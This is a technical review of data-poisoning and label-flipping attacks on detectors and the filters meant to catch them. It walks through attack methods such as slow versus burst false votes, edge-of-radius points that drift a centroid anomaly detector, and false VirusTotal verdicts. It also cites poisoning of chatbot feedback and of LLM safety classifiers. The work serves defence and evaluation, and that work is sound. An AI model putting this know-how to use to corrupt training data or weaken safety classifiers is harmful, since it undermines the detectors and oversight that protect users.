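The best early comparison concerns support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them while tolerating some records on the wrong side. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, a preliminary study, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) examined how well SVMs withstand deliberate data manipulation and proposed a modified SVM to resist wrong labels. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the modified SVM withstood random flips but was still badly harmed by ALFA.

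Their main experiment used ten public datasets, with balanced classes and 800 test records each. They compared ALFA with three simpler rules. One flips labels at random. Nearest-first flips the records closest to the boundary, as a labeller might who gets the hard cases wrong. Furthest-first flips the records that are easiest to judge. They increased the number of flips until the error rate reached 50%, at which point the detector is no better than a coin toss, and averaged over 60 repetitions. The table gives the share of labels each rule had to flip, averaged over the ten datasets, with 200 training records in each:

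| Rule | Linear SVM | SVM with an RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Furthest-first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

A linear SVM draws a flat boundary, while an RBF (radial basis function) kernel lets the boundary curve around small groups of records, so single labels matter more and the SVM is easier to corrupt. With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flipped labels on all ten datasets. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert claim the same for the linear SVM, but their own figures don't support it. With 200 records, ALFA needed fewer flips than every other rule on only four datasets, and furthest-first did equally well on average. An experimenter who tests a linear detector may get most of the strength of an optimised attack by flipping the obvious cases.

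The reason lies in how these machines count errors. An SVM gives each record a score, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and the label y is 1 or −1. The penalty in training, called hinge loss, is

loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

A clearly abusive comment with a score of 3 has no penalty when its label is right and a penalty of 4 when the label is flipped. For a borderline comment with a score of 0.2, the flip raises the penalty from 0.8 to 1.2. Flipping the clearly abusive comment's label therefore adds ten times as much penalty, and so more pressure to move the boundary. That flip is also easier to catch, because the comment sits among many similar ones that still have the right label. Paudice and colleagues' defence, nearest-neighbour relabelling, relies on this.

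Random flips also tend to cancel out, because they push the boundary in both directions. In a small artificial example with two features, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert flipped 20 of 100 labels. Random flips hardly changed the error rate, but flips chosen by ALFA raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. They concluded that learning methods designed to withstand random noise may be less robust than they appear, because an adversary can do more harm than random noise.

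Their figures also suggest that an adversary needs more flips to cause a general loss of accuracy as honest data grows, whereas the backdoors in language models took a near-constant number of documents. When the training set grew from 100 to 300 records, the number of labels that ALFA had to flip rose from roughly 30 to 78 for the linear machine (29.5% to 26.0% of the set) and from roughly 8 to 38 for the other (8.0% to 12.6%). However, current detectors learn from thousands of times as many records as this.

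### Why some detectors suffer more

Some kinds of detector fit false labels much more closely than others. After Aryal and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, their decision tree, which sorts items through a branching series of yes-or-no questions, matched 96.8% of the training labels. A detector unaffected by the flips could have matched at most 90%, so the tree had memorised most of the false labels, as had the random forest, which combines many trees. Logistic regression matched 84.5%, almost exactly the figure expected if the flips had not changed its predictions. These figures come from the training data, so the doubts about the test set do not apply to them.

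Pontes and colleagues tested three of these models on their Android datasets. In their random attack, they relabelled 5% to 30% of the malware as harmless and left the harmless apps alone. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits data with unequal classes: 1 means every verdict is right and 0 is no better than guessing. These are the scores on four of the datasets, first without flips and then with 30% of the malware relabelled:

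| Dataset | SVM | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroCrawl (first version) | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.70 |
| Drebin-215 | 0.96 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.95 → 0.83 |
| KronoDroid (emulator) | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.94 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.77 |
| Adroit | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

On the first three datasets, the SVM lost the least and the single tree lost the most. On Drebin-215 and KronoDroid, the forest was the best detector on clean data and the SVM was the best on corrupted data, so an operator who compared them only on clean data would have picked the forest, which poisoning hurts more. The test was more severe on some datasets than on others. Malware makes up 10.5% of AndroCrawl, so relabelling 30% of it corrupts about 3% of the dataset, compared with about 13% for KronoDroid.

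On Adroit, the forest performed much better after the attack. Without flips, a third of the apps it flagged were harmless. Relabelling malware as harmless makes a detector more reluctant to flag anything, which may have helped one that flagged too much. Duplicates, which make up 85% of that dataset, may also have contributed. A rise in the score after poisoning suggests a problem with the original detector or dataset, which can be found only by including a run without flips.

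Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, compared ten models and found a similar order of robustness. They randomly flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each class. A multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) and an SVM were the most robust. One type of boosting, which builds small trees in sequence so that each corrects the last, also held up well. The random forest was the least robust, and its accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels were flipped. XGBoost and LightGBM, two faster forms of boosting, did only slightly better. Aryal and colleagues, by contrast, had counted the random forest among their more robust models.

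The SVM's accuracy barely moved until more than 60% of the labels were false. Its task was to sort malware into seven families, rather than to tell malware from harmless software. If 60% of the labels in one family are false and spread evenly over the other six, each wrong family gets 10% and the right one keeps 40%. With that even spread, the right label stays the most common until about 86% of the labels are false. In a detector with two classes, it stays the most common only until half the labels in each class are false.

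These rankings also come from random flips, and they may not hold against an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. SVMs did well in both comparisons, yet Xiao, Xiao and Eckert needed to flip only 11% of the labels, on average, to reduce one kind of SVM to chance accuracy. A model that averages over many records can tolerate scattered errors but still be easy to skew with errors that all point the same way.

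### Half a percent of false labels

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* gives a recent example of very few false labels doing severe harm. The experimenters added malware that automatic tools had altered to evade detection to the training data of a LightGBM detector, and varied the share of these samples with false labels. They removed some existing records to keep the classes balanced. The test therefore adds mislabelled records instead of flipping the labels of stored ones. The experimenters then measured the evasion rate, the share of other altered malware that the detector missed.

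On the dataset sorted by malware family, the detector trained without added samples let through 26.1% of the altered malware. When mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports an evasion rate of 92.8%. The F1 score on the ordinary test set was 0.996 in both cases, but that set contained none of the altered malware, so the score could not reflect the change.

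Unlike most label-flip experiments, the study also tested the same kind of samples with correct labels. With these, the evasion rate generally fell below 26.1%, so the false labels caused the harm, not the altered programs themselves. The added samples still helped when 10% of them had the wrong label, but from 20% upwards evasion rose markedly, and the detector did worse than if it had never seen them.

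The jump may be so large partly because the dataset holds many similar samples from few families. The clean detector's F1 score dropped from 0.996 to 0.43 on a second, more varied dataset, so it had learnt to recognise only a narrow range of malware. A detector trained on the varied dataset let through 72.9% of the altered malware before any poisoning, which left less room for harm, and it benefited from the added samples even when 20% of them had false labels. For each dataset, the experimenters trained 99 poisoned detectors, one for each combination of budget and error rate, so small differences between neighbouring combinations could be chance, but the rise from 26% to 93% is far too large for that.

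## How is anomalous feedback simulated?

A label-flip experiment corrupts labels all at once, then retrains the detector once. On a working platform, feedback comes in every day and the detector keeps changing in response. Anomalous feedback consists of false reports, votes, analyst decisions or third-party verdicts that reach training and differ from what honest sources would send.

An experiment that flips a fixed set of labels leaves out four features of feedback. Feedback arrives over time, so a false vote cast this week can change the detector that judges next week's comments. It comes from sources that the platform can tell apart, such as accounts or antivirus vendors, so a filter can check the source as well as the record. Some of it depends on the detector's own verdicts, because readers can report a threat only if the detector let it through. Finally, many small shifts in the same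 direction can add up to a large change in the detector without any one week looking unusual.

### Replaying a dated stream

An experimenter can simulate these effects offline by replaying stored feedback in the order it arrived and inserting false votes. For the comment platform, this requires several months of comments with their posting times, and every vote with its account and time. The program replays the data one week at a time and retrains the detector on the platform's usual schedule, using only the feedback that had arrived by then. This restriction matters because labels often arrive late. If a comment posted on Monday got its first report on Thursday, a replay that used the report on Tuesday would produce a better detector than the platform could have had.

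The first few weeks should contain no false votes, to show how much the detector changes from week to week on its own. After that, the experimenter inserts false votes from a set number of accounts at a set rate:

total false votes = accounts × votes per account per week × weeks

The votes have to go through the platform's labelling rule. If the majority of votes decides a comment's label, one false vote against two honest ones doesn't change it, so 2,000 false votes may produce far fewer than 2,000 false labels. The experimenter should log both numbers. The accounts that cast false votes should also cast some ordinary ones, since an account that casts only false votes is unrealistically easy to spot.

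After each round, the experimenter saves the detector and records how many false labels were in its training set, its two error rates and its attack success rate. Two test sets with clean labels are useful. A fixed set shows whether the detector has changed, and a set from the following week shows whether it can handle current abuse. The experimenter then repeats the whole replay without the false votes and compares the two runs round by round, because abuse changes over time and a detector may get worse in week 12 even if nobody attacks it.

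### When the detector shapes its own feedback

Suppose a platform receives 25,000 comments a week, 2,500 of them abusive. Readers report 60% of the abuse that gets through, and the platform labels unreported comments "harmless". A detector with a false negative rate of 10% lets 250 abusive comments through each week. Readers don't report 100 of these, so they enter the training data with false labels even without an adversary. If an adversary's false votes raise the rate to 20%, the number of false labels rises to 200. The extra 100 a week arise because honest readers didn't report the abuse, and they continue for as long as the detector stays worse, even if the adversary has stopped.

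A stored stream cannot reproduce this effect by itself, because its votes are reactions to the detector running at the time. If the old detector blocked a threat and the retrained one passes it, the stream contains no reader reports about it. The experimenter has to simulate those readers, for example by assigning a 60% chance of a report to each abusive comment that the detector passes. Running the replay once with the stored votes and once with simulated readers shows how much of the damage comes from the loop. The reporting rate is a guess, so it makes sense to try several values.

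### A burst against a slow stream

An adversary with 100 accounts that can each cast 20 votes could use them all in one week or cast one vote per account per week for 20 weeks. Suppose that each vote gives one abusive comment a false "harmless" label, and that the platform retrains every week. The table counts the false labels in the training set if the platform trains on the last four weeks (100,000 comments) and if it keeps everything:

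| Round | Burst, four weeks kept | Slow, four weeks kept | Burst, all kept | Slow, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 20 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When the training set covers four weeks, the burst mislabels a fifth of the abusive comments in it for four rounds, while the slow stream never mislabels more than 4%. Which does more harm depends on how many false labels the adversary needs at one time. Like the 2,000 flips in the earlier example, the burst pushes the share of borderline jokes labelled abusive below half until the false labels drop out of the window. The slow stream lowers that share only from 60% to 57.6% and probably achieves nothing. But if the adversary has ten targets and needs just ten false labels for each, the slow stream keeps at least 100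 false labels in the training set for 23 rounds, compared with only four for the burst.

The burst is also much easier to notice, because it mislabels four fifths of one week's abuse, compared with 4% a week for the slow stream. A check that compares each new detector with last week's could miss the slow stream because each weekly change is small, so the experimenter should also compare every detector with the last one from before the attack. If the platform keeps all its data, the burst has another advantage for the adversary, because its 2,000 false labels are in the data from the start and stay there.

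### Spam that the filter learns from

Anomalous feedback can do harm even when it is correctly labelled. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary could ruin a spam filter just by sending it mail. They assumed an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes, a filter that scores words by how often they occur in spam, on all the mail its users receive. The adversary sends spam full of ordinary words, and it is correctly labelled as spam. After retraining, the filter associates those words with spam and holds back legitimate mail.

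With 101 such messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter became so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing from it. The attack was larger than this percentage suggests, because when attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

Nelson and colleagues also tested an adversary who wants to block one message, such as a competitor's bid. When the adversary had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the message and sent 100 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 messages, the filter misclassified the target message 32% of the time.

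They assumed periodic retraining, for instance every week, but mostly used cross-validation, which repeatedly divides one pool of mail into training and test portions. This shows how the filter behaves after it has learned from the attack mail. Replaying the periodic retraining would also show how many weeks the adversary needs and whether the filter recovers afterwards.

### How far can a slow stream push?

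An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so it needs no labelled attacks. When it keeps learning from the traffic it accepts, its own classifications serve as feedback. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates ways of poisoning a detector that models normal network behaviour and presents a defence.

A year later, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the mathematics for a very simple detector. It represents each item of traffic as a point and keeps the average, c, of the points it has learned from. It flags a new point x if x lies further from c than a fixed radius r. If it accepts x, the average moves:

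new c = c + (x − c) / n

where n is the number of points that the average represents. The adversary wants the detector to accept an attack that lies outside the radius. Sending a burst of points that look just like the attack would be useless, because the detector would flag them and learn nothing from them. The adversary instead sends points at the very edge of the radius, on the side nearest the attack. Each one moves the average by r/n, so the next can lie slightly further out.

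The number of points this takes depends on the detector's memory. If it forgets old traffic at a steady rate, n stays the same and every step has the same length. If it remembers everything, n grows and the steps keep getting shorter. To move the average by D radii, the adversary needs about

n × D points if n stays the same

n × (e^D − 1) points if n grows

If n starts at 1,000, moving the average by three radii takes 3,000 points in the first case and about 19,000 in the second. Moving it by five radii takes 5,000 and about 147,000. Kloft and Laskov credit the exponential result to earlier work. They point out that unlimited memory also makes a detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes.

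These numbers assume that the adversary sends all the traffic. On a real network, honest traffic keeps pulling the average back. If the adversary's share of the traffic is ν, and the detector accepts all the honest traffic, which stays centred where it was, a detector with constant n stops moving on average when

distance moved = r × ν / (1 − ν)

An adversary with 10% of the traffic can move the average by about a ninth of a radius, and one with half the traffic can move it by a full radius. Sending traffic for longer doesn't raise these limits. Kloft and Laskov proved that constraining the adversary can put a strict upper bound on its gain, and their tests on real web traffic supported their bounds.

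Attacking slowly can therefore hurt the adversary, because spreading the same number of points over a longer period lowers its share of the traffic and so reduces how far the average can move. The formula applies only to this kind of averaging detector, but a replay can show whether a more complicated detector also levels off under a slow stream or keeps drifting.

### Harmless apps with malicious labels

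Malware detectors get much of their feedback from other programs. People who build training sets often take files and verdicts from VirusTotal and label a file "malicious" if enough antivirus engines flag it. An adversary who can cause false verdicts there can corrupt the labels without access to the training set.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, studied what happens when harmless Android apps enter training with the label "malicious". To see whether such labels can arise, they submitted 160 altered harmless apps to VirusTotal. An average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each app, and every app was flagged by at least one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which had gone through the same processing without the crucial change. VirusTotal then agreed to the researchers' request to delete the 160 apps, and they simulated the poisoning on their own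 copy of the data.

That data contained about 40,000 apps, half of them malware. They trained five detectors on ten random splits, with 80% of the apps used for training, and gave false labels to between 1% and 20% of the training set. They mislabeled only harmless apps, so 1% of the training set (328 apps) was about 2% of its harmless apps, and 20% was about 40% of them.

Every detector gives each app a score and flags the app if the score exceeds a threshold. Lan and colleagues set the threshold after training so that the false positive rate was 1% or 0.1%. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught when none, 1% or 20% of the labels were false. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan are published methods for turning an app into features.

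| Detector | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, Drebin | 92.4% → 91.4% → 57.3% | 60.1% → 56.9% → 23.4% |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 96.5% → 96.0% → 91.3% | 85.2% → 83.9% → 71.8% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 90.3% → 88.3% → 46.7% | 54.9% → 43.3% → 7.9% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 85.8% → 85.0% → 80.5% | 60.0% → 56.4% → 40.8% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 88.4% → 88.5% → 81.6% | 67.8% → 66.0% → 56.2% |

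Labeling harmless apps as malicious makes a detector miss more malware because it raises the scores of harmless apps. The threshold then has to rise to keep the false positive rate at 1%, and more malware falls below it. When Lan and colleagues instead required the detectors to catch 95% of malware, the false labels caused more false alarms. With 20% false labels, the linear SVM's false positive rate rose from 1.7% to 12.0%. An operator who kept the old threshold would also see more false alarms.

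Lan and colleagues say that 1% false labels is enough to put detectors out of service, but these figures don't support that. At the looser threshold, no detector lost more than two percentage points. At the strict threshold, the neural network lost almost 12 points, but its results varied by about that much between splits anyway.

In a more worrying, targeted attack, Lan and colleagues tried to make detectors flag the genuine TikTok app as malware. They added slightly different versions of its features to the training set, all labelled "malicious". With five of these samples, or 0.015% of the training set, four of the five detectors flagged TikTok in all ten runs at the looser threshold, and the neural network did so in eight. The detectors still caught almost the same share of malware across the whole test set.

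At the strict threshold, the results varied widely between models. The linear SVM never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 false records. The boosted trees flagged it in none of the runs with five false records, half of those with 50 and all of those with 500. With only five, the random forests flagged it in eight or nine runs out of ten. These results cover a single app, and one with more unusual features might be easier or harder to get flagged. But they show that an experiment should report the attack success rate at the threshold the operator uses.

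Lan and colleagues also tried a filter that compares each record's label with those of its nearest neighbours. Against 100 false TikTok records, it made little or no difference at the looser threshold, probably because the false records were one another's neighbours and all had the same label. At the strict threshold, some settings stopped the attack on the random forests, but the MaMaDroid forest then caught only 9% of malware instead of 56%.

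### Thirteen engines and 60 targets

Yang and colleagues attacked malware detectors by labeling malware as harmless and harmless programs as malicious in the training data. They used 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malware. They labeled the files by running 13 antivirus engines on their own machines, and counted a file as harmless only if all 13 agreed. They repeated the tests with labels from Microsoft Defender alone. The eight detectors they tested covered six kinds of features, including raw bytes, program structure and images made from a file's contents.

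The clean detectors judged all 60 targets correctly, half of them malicious and half harmless. For each target, between five and 100 altered versions with the wrong label entered the training set. The detectors then judged the original, unaltered targets. These are the attack success rates, averaged over all eight:

| False records per target | Share of training data per target | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 engines |
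|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The shares in the table are per target, but the experiment attacked all 60 targets together. Yang and colleagues report that, at the largest amount, the false records for all 60 made up 3.711% of the training data. They also attacked two programs separately, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 false records for either one, all eight detectors misjudged it, so 0.06% of the training data was enough at least for those two.

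Combining 13 engines made the attack only slightly less successful. With 100 records per target, the detectors misjudged 96.66% of the malware and 87.50% of the harmless software. The rate was higher for malware even though one malicious verdict was enough to label a file "malicious", which should have made passing malware off as harmless the harder task. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harmless files needed larger changes to deceive the engines, so the altered files resembled the originals less closely.

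The average F1 score fell slightly, from 97.43% for the clean detectors to between 97.28% and 97.37% for the poisoned ones, depending on the label source and the targets. Each poisoned average covers all five amounts of poison, so it doesn't show the effect of the largest amount alone.

Yang and colleagues then tried six published defences against the largest attack. Five remove suspicious records, and the sixth trains several detectors on separate parts of the data and combines their votes. The attack still succeeded 82% to 87% of the time with the 13-engine labels and 89% to 93% of the time with Microsoft Defender's labels.

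Each of the five filters deleted the 5% of records in each class that looked most suspicious, more than the roughly 3.7% that was poisoned. A perfect ranking would have removed all of the poison, so the filters failed because they ranked the wrong records as suspicious. Some combinations did better than average. For example, one filter reduced the attack's success rate on one image-based detector from 100% to 55%.

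### Files that may never reach training

The experiment's main limitation is that it assumes every file the adversary submits enters the training set with its false label. A real dataset builder may take only a sample of the available files, remove near-duplicates, rescan files months later or have someone check doubtful ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test any of these safeguards.

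Their own figures show how much the builder's collection method affects the attack. If a builder takes one in ten submitted files at random, 100 submissions per target put about ten in the training set. With ten false records per target and 13 engines, the attack succeeded 70% of the time instead of 92%. The adversary could compensate by submitting 1,000 files per target, but that many similar files would be easier to notice. Removing near-duplicates could work better than random sampling, because all the false records for a target derive from the same program.

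It is also uncertain whether altered files would receive false labels. When Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal, the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the threshold of about ten that dataset builders commonly use. For 30 altered malware samples, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so a builder would still have labelled a typical one "malicious". The VirusTotal tests therefore support the claim that legitimate software is at risk, but the evidence that malware could enter training as "harmless" comes from the 13-engine set-up.

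Neither antivirus study replayed files and verdicts in date order. Lan and colleagues split their apps at random, and Yang and colleagues split their files by malware type. In both studies, all the false labels were present when training began. A replay could assign each file a submission date and each verdict a date on which it might change, then collect files as a real builder would. This would show how long a false label must persist to do harm, and whether a later scan corrects it in time.

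### Votes on chatbot answers

User votes can also influence systems that write text. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated a user whose dishonest votes on a chatbot's answers are used in the model's next round of training. The user could choose the questions and the votes but not write the answers. In the standard test, 10% of 2,000 training examples came from this user and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. The main results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards.

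After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal or object in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. At the standard amount of poison, it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions, perhaps because the votes only had to make an existing behavior more common. A second training method also gave much smaller effects, 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

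Testing only multiple-choice questions would have greatly overstated the danger from false facts. The number of dishonest votes mattered more than their share, much as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

AI companies also retrain safety classifiers, which screen requests to their models, on newly reported attacks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data could make such a classifier flag up to 100% of certain harmless requests or miss up to 96% of harmful ones.

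## How does quarantine choose records, and how is its catch measured?

A quarantine filter gives each incoming record a suspicion score and holds back the records that score above a cut-off. The score measures a trace, a property that the filter's designer expects poisoned records to have and clean ones to lack. For example, a false label may clash with the labels of similar records, or hundreds of records may come from one account. No trace appears in every attack. Most of the experiments below delete suspect records permanently, whereas a platform would hold them until someone had checked them. Until that check, the detector trains on the same data either way.

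### Counting the catch

Suppose the comment platform tries a new filter on its 100,000 records, 2,000 of which are poisoned. The filter holds back 5,000 records, and the experimenter's list shows that 1,200 of them are poisoned. Four figures describe the result:

catch rate = poisoned records held / all poisoned records = 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%

precision = poisoned records held / all records held = 1,200 / 5,000 = 24%

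clean data withheld = clean records held / all clean records = 3,800 / 98,000 = 3.9%

residual poison = poisoned records left / all records left = 800 / 95,000 = 0.84%

These figures mean little without the quarantine rate, here 5%, because a filter that held back everything would have a catch rate of 100%. It helps to compare the filter with a random choice of 5,000 records and with a perfect one:

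| Choice of 5,000 records | Catch rate | Precision | Clean data withheld | Residual poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% (100 records) | 2% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| The platform's filter | 60% | 24% | 3.9% | 0.84% |
| Perfect | 100% | 40% | 3.1% | 0% |

Even a perfect filter has a precision of only 40%, because it has to fill the other 3,000 places with clean records. The quarantine rate can also limit the catch rate. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for collections of captioned pictures used to train models that handle both images and text. When a fifth of one collection was poisoned, a version that always deleted 5% could catch at most a quarter of the poison, and the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. With a version that set the amount automatically, the attack succeeded 4.0% of the time.

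Precision falls as poison gets rarer. If only 200 of the platform's records were poisoned and the filter still caught 60% of them and withheld 3.9% of the clean data, it would hold 120 poisoned records and about 3,870 clean ones. Its precision would be 3%, so a moderator would have to check about 33 records for each poisoned one found. The experiment should also include a run with no attack, because an operator will be in that situation most of the time. Every record held in such a run is a false alarm. Li and colleagues ran that case too, and their filter deleted 5% to 10% of clean collections from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture.

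Some published figures use a cut-off that no operator could set, because setting it requires a list of the poisoned records. Dey and Islam, for example, compare filters by how many clean pictures each one loses to catch 90% of the poison. This is a fair way to compare filters, but with a cut-off that needs no list, their best filter caught 91.3% of the poison in the attack that turned trucks into deer and only 67.7% in the attack that turned dogs into cats.

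### Labels that clash with similar records

If most of the comments that resemble a threat are labelled "abusive", a threat labelled "harmless" stands out. A nearest-neighbour filter finds the k most similar records and calculates

disagreement = neighbours with a different label / k

With k = 20 and 17 neighbours labelled "abusive", the threat scores 0.85. Paudice and colleagues used a variant that corrects labels instead of holding records back. It gives a record the most common label among its neighbours if a large enough share of them have it. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, this brought the error rate close to what it was with clean labels on the breast cancer and spam data, and left it slightly higher on handwritten digits. Without an attack, it made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some labels that were already correct. They used a small trusted set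 to choose the number of neighbours.

The trace is strongest deep inside a class and weakest where classes overlap. A joke of the kind that is abusive 60% of the time has neighbours with both labels, so it looks suspicious whichever label it has. The trace also disappears when poisoned records are one another's neighbours, as the false TikTok records probably were in Lan and colleagues' test. The score is also coarse, because with 20 neighbours it can take only 21 values. In the truck attack, 396 pictures tied for the highest score. Dey and Islam broke such ties by dataset order, so a filter with a small quarantine rate would in effect have chosen among those pictures arbitrarily.

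A related filter compares each record with the centre of its class, which is the average of the features of all records with that label:

suspicion = similarity to the nearest other centre − similarity to the centre of its own label

False labels shift these class centres, so Dey and Islam calculated each one twice, leaving out the most distant 20% of the class the second time. To catch 90% of the poisoned pictures, this filter also removed 69 clean ones in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack. It may do worse on a class that contains several unlike groups. For example, threats, insults and scams could all be labelled "abusive" but share little vocabulary, so their average might resemble none of them.

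Both filters depend on how they measure similarity. In a controlled test, Dey and Islam kept the nearest-neighbour rule and changed only the features it used. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. In the dog attack the results were:

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
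| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same classifier trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

No defender has the last option, but it shows that the classifier's features would have worked well if it had not learned from false labels. Training on those labels had made its features for the mislabelled dogs similar to those for cats. A platform that wants to check its labels should therefore compare comments using a language model that has not been trained on them. DINOv2 had an advantage here because it can sort these pictures with 96.3% accuracy without training on them. New slang or an unfamiliar kind of program might not form such clear groups.

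An operator can check in advance whether a dataset leaves room for false labels that do not clash with those of similar records. For each pair of classes, Dey and Islam counted the pictures in one class that could be given the other's label without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours. There were none for trucks labelled as deer, and the class-centre filter stopped that attack completely. The counts for the three other pairs they attacked were 72, 82 and 265, and about 24% of the attacks on each pair still succeeded. The success rate did not vary with the size of the count once it was above zero, although they attacked only one pair with a count of zero. The check requires correct labels, so the operator would have to run it on data they already trust.

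### Labels that are hard or easy to learn

Training loss, the penalty for fitting a record badly, is the trace that takes the least extra work to measure, because the operator trains a detector anyway. A false label should be hard to fit, so its loss should be high. But selecting records by loss worked poorly in Dey and Islam's tests. Catching 90% of the poison meant also quarantining 14,382 clean pictures in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack, well over half the dataset. By the end of training, the classifier had fitted many of the false labels, so their loss no longer stood out.

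Backdoored records can instead have unusually low loss, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easy for the model to learn. *Confusion Training*, a defence that *SAGE* includes for comparison, makes these records easier to detect by training a model on the suspect data together with clean records that have random labels. The random labels disrupt ordinary patterns but not the link between the trigger and its label, so the records that the model still fits are the suspicious ones. The defence reduced one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 10%, but another's only from 90% to 81%. Low loss is unlikely to reveal false labels on comments without a trigger, because they give the model no such easy pattern to learn.

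### Outliers within a class

Spectral filters look within one class for a direction in feature space along which the records vary unusually, and flag the records that lie furthest out. They do not check whether a label fits. The method relies on poisoned records sharing something, such as a trigger, that separates them from the rest. SPECTRE, one of these filters, first estimates the normal spread of the class using a method that a few odd records cannot distort, then rescales the data so that ordinary variation does not hide the poison.

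To catch 90% of the poison in the truck attack, SPECTRE removed 8,555 clean pictures and the older method of spectral signatures removed 11,145, compared with 69 for the class-centre filter. Both methods also need more computation, because they examine the features of a classifier that must first be trained on the poisoned data. Dey and Islam put the total computation for SPECTRE at two training runs, compared with 1.08 for a filter that uses DINOv2.

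Using DINOv2 may not help filters of this type. Activation clustering, which divides each class into two groups and treats one as suspect, had an AUROC of 0.903 within the target class of the dog attack when it used the poisoned classifier's features. With DINOv2 features it scored 0.122, far worse than chance. The poisoned classifier grouped the poisoned pictures together because it had learned the trigger, which DINOv2 had not. These filters therefore depend on features that the poison has influenced, unlike neighbour filters, which need features it has not influenced. These filters may also fail when there are too few poisoned records to form a group.

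Applying the cut-off incorrectly can make a spectral filter look much worse than it is. SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. Dey and Islam first deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring pictures from the whole dataset, but 2,372 of them came from classes that weren't poisoned, and the catch rate was 23%. Deleting the same number from the poisoned class alone would have caught 80.5%. In their final tests, they deleted an equal share of every class, as SPECTRE's designers intended.

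### Records that lower the score

Some filters test how a record affects the detector's performance. In a method called "reject on negative impact", the operator trains the detector with and without the record, tests both versions on held-out examples with correct labels, and rejects the record if including it makes the score worse. Paudice and colleagues say this is effective in some cases but too slow for large datasets. The platform would need about 100,000 extra training runs to test each comment separately. Later methods estimate a record's influence without retraining.

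The rule suits attacks that aim to degrade the detector overall but, like an ordinary test, it can miss damage to a few chosen targets. Testing records one at a time can also miss records that do harm only as a group. If an adversary must flip 60 of 100 labels to change how the detector classifies a certain threat, adding any one of those 60 records to a clean training set won't change the classification.

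Poisoned records can even improve a model's accuracy on its normal task. In an attack called Shadowcast, poisoned pictures teach a model to confuse one subject with another. When Li and colleagues removed all of this poison and kept all the clean data, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 69.5%. They trained only one model for each condition, but a second attack showed a similar drop. A rule that rejects records that lower accuracy would probably have kept these.

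### Comparison with a trusted set

A trusted set gives the filter something reliable to compare records with. Most such filters use only examples that someone has confirmed to be clean, sometimes thousands of them. *SAGE* tests a filter of the same name that also uses confirmed poison. In the standard test on CIFAR-10 it had 22 examples: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. An image model trained on other pictures measures how similar each record is to the 22 examples, and the filter takes a weighted average:

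suspicion = total weight of the poisoned examples / total weight of all examples

More similar examples count for more, and the filter removes a picture if the result is at least 0.5.

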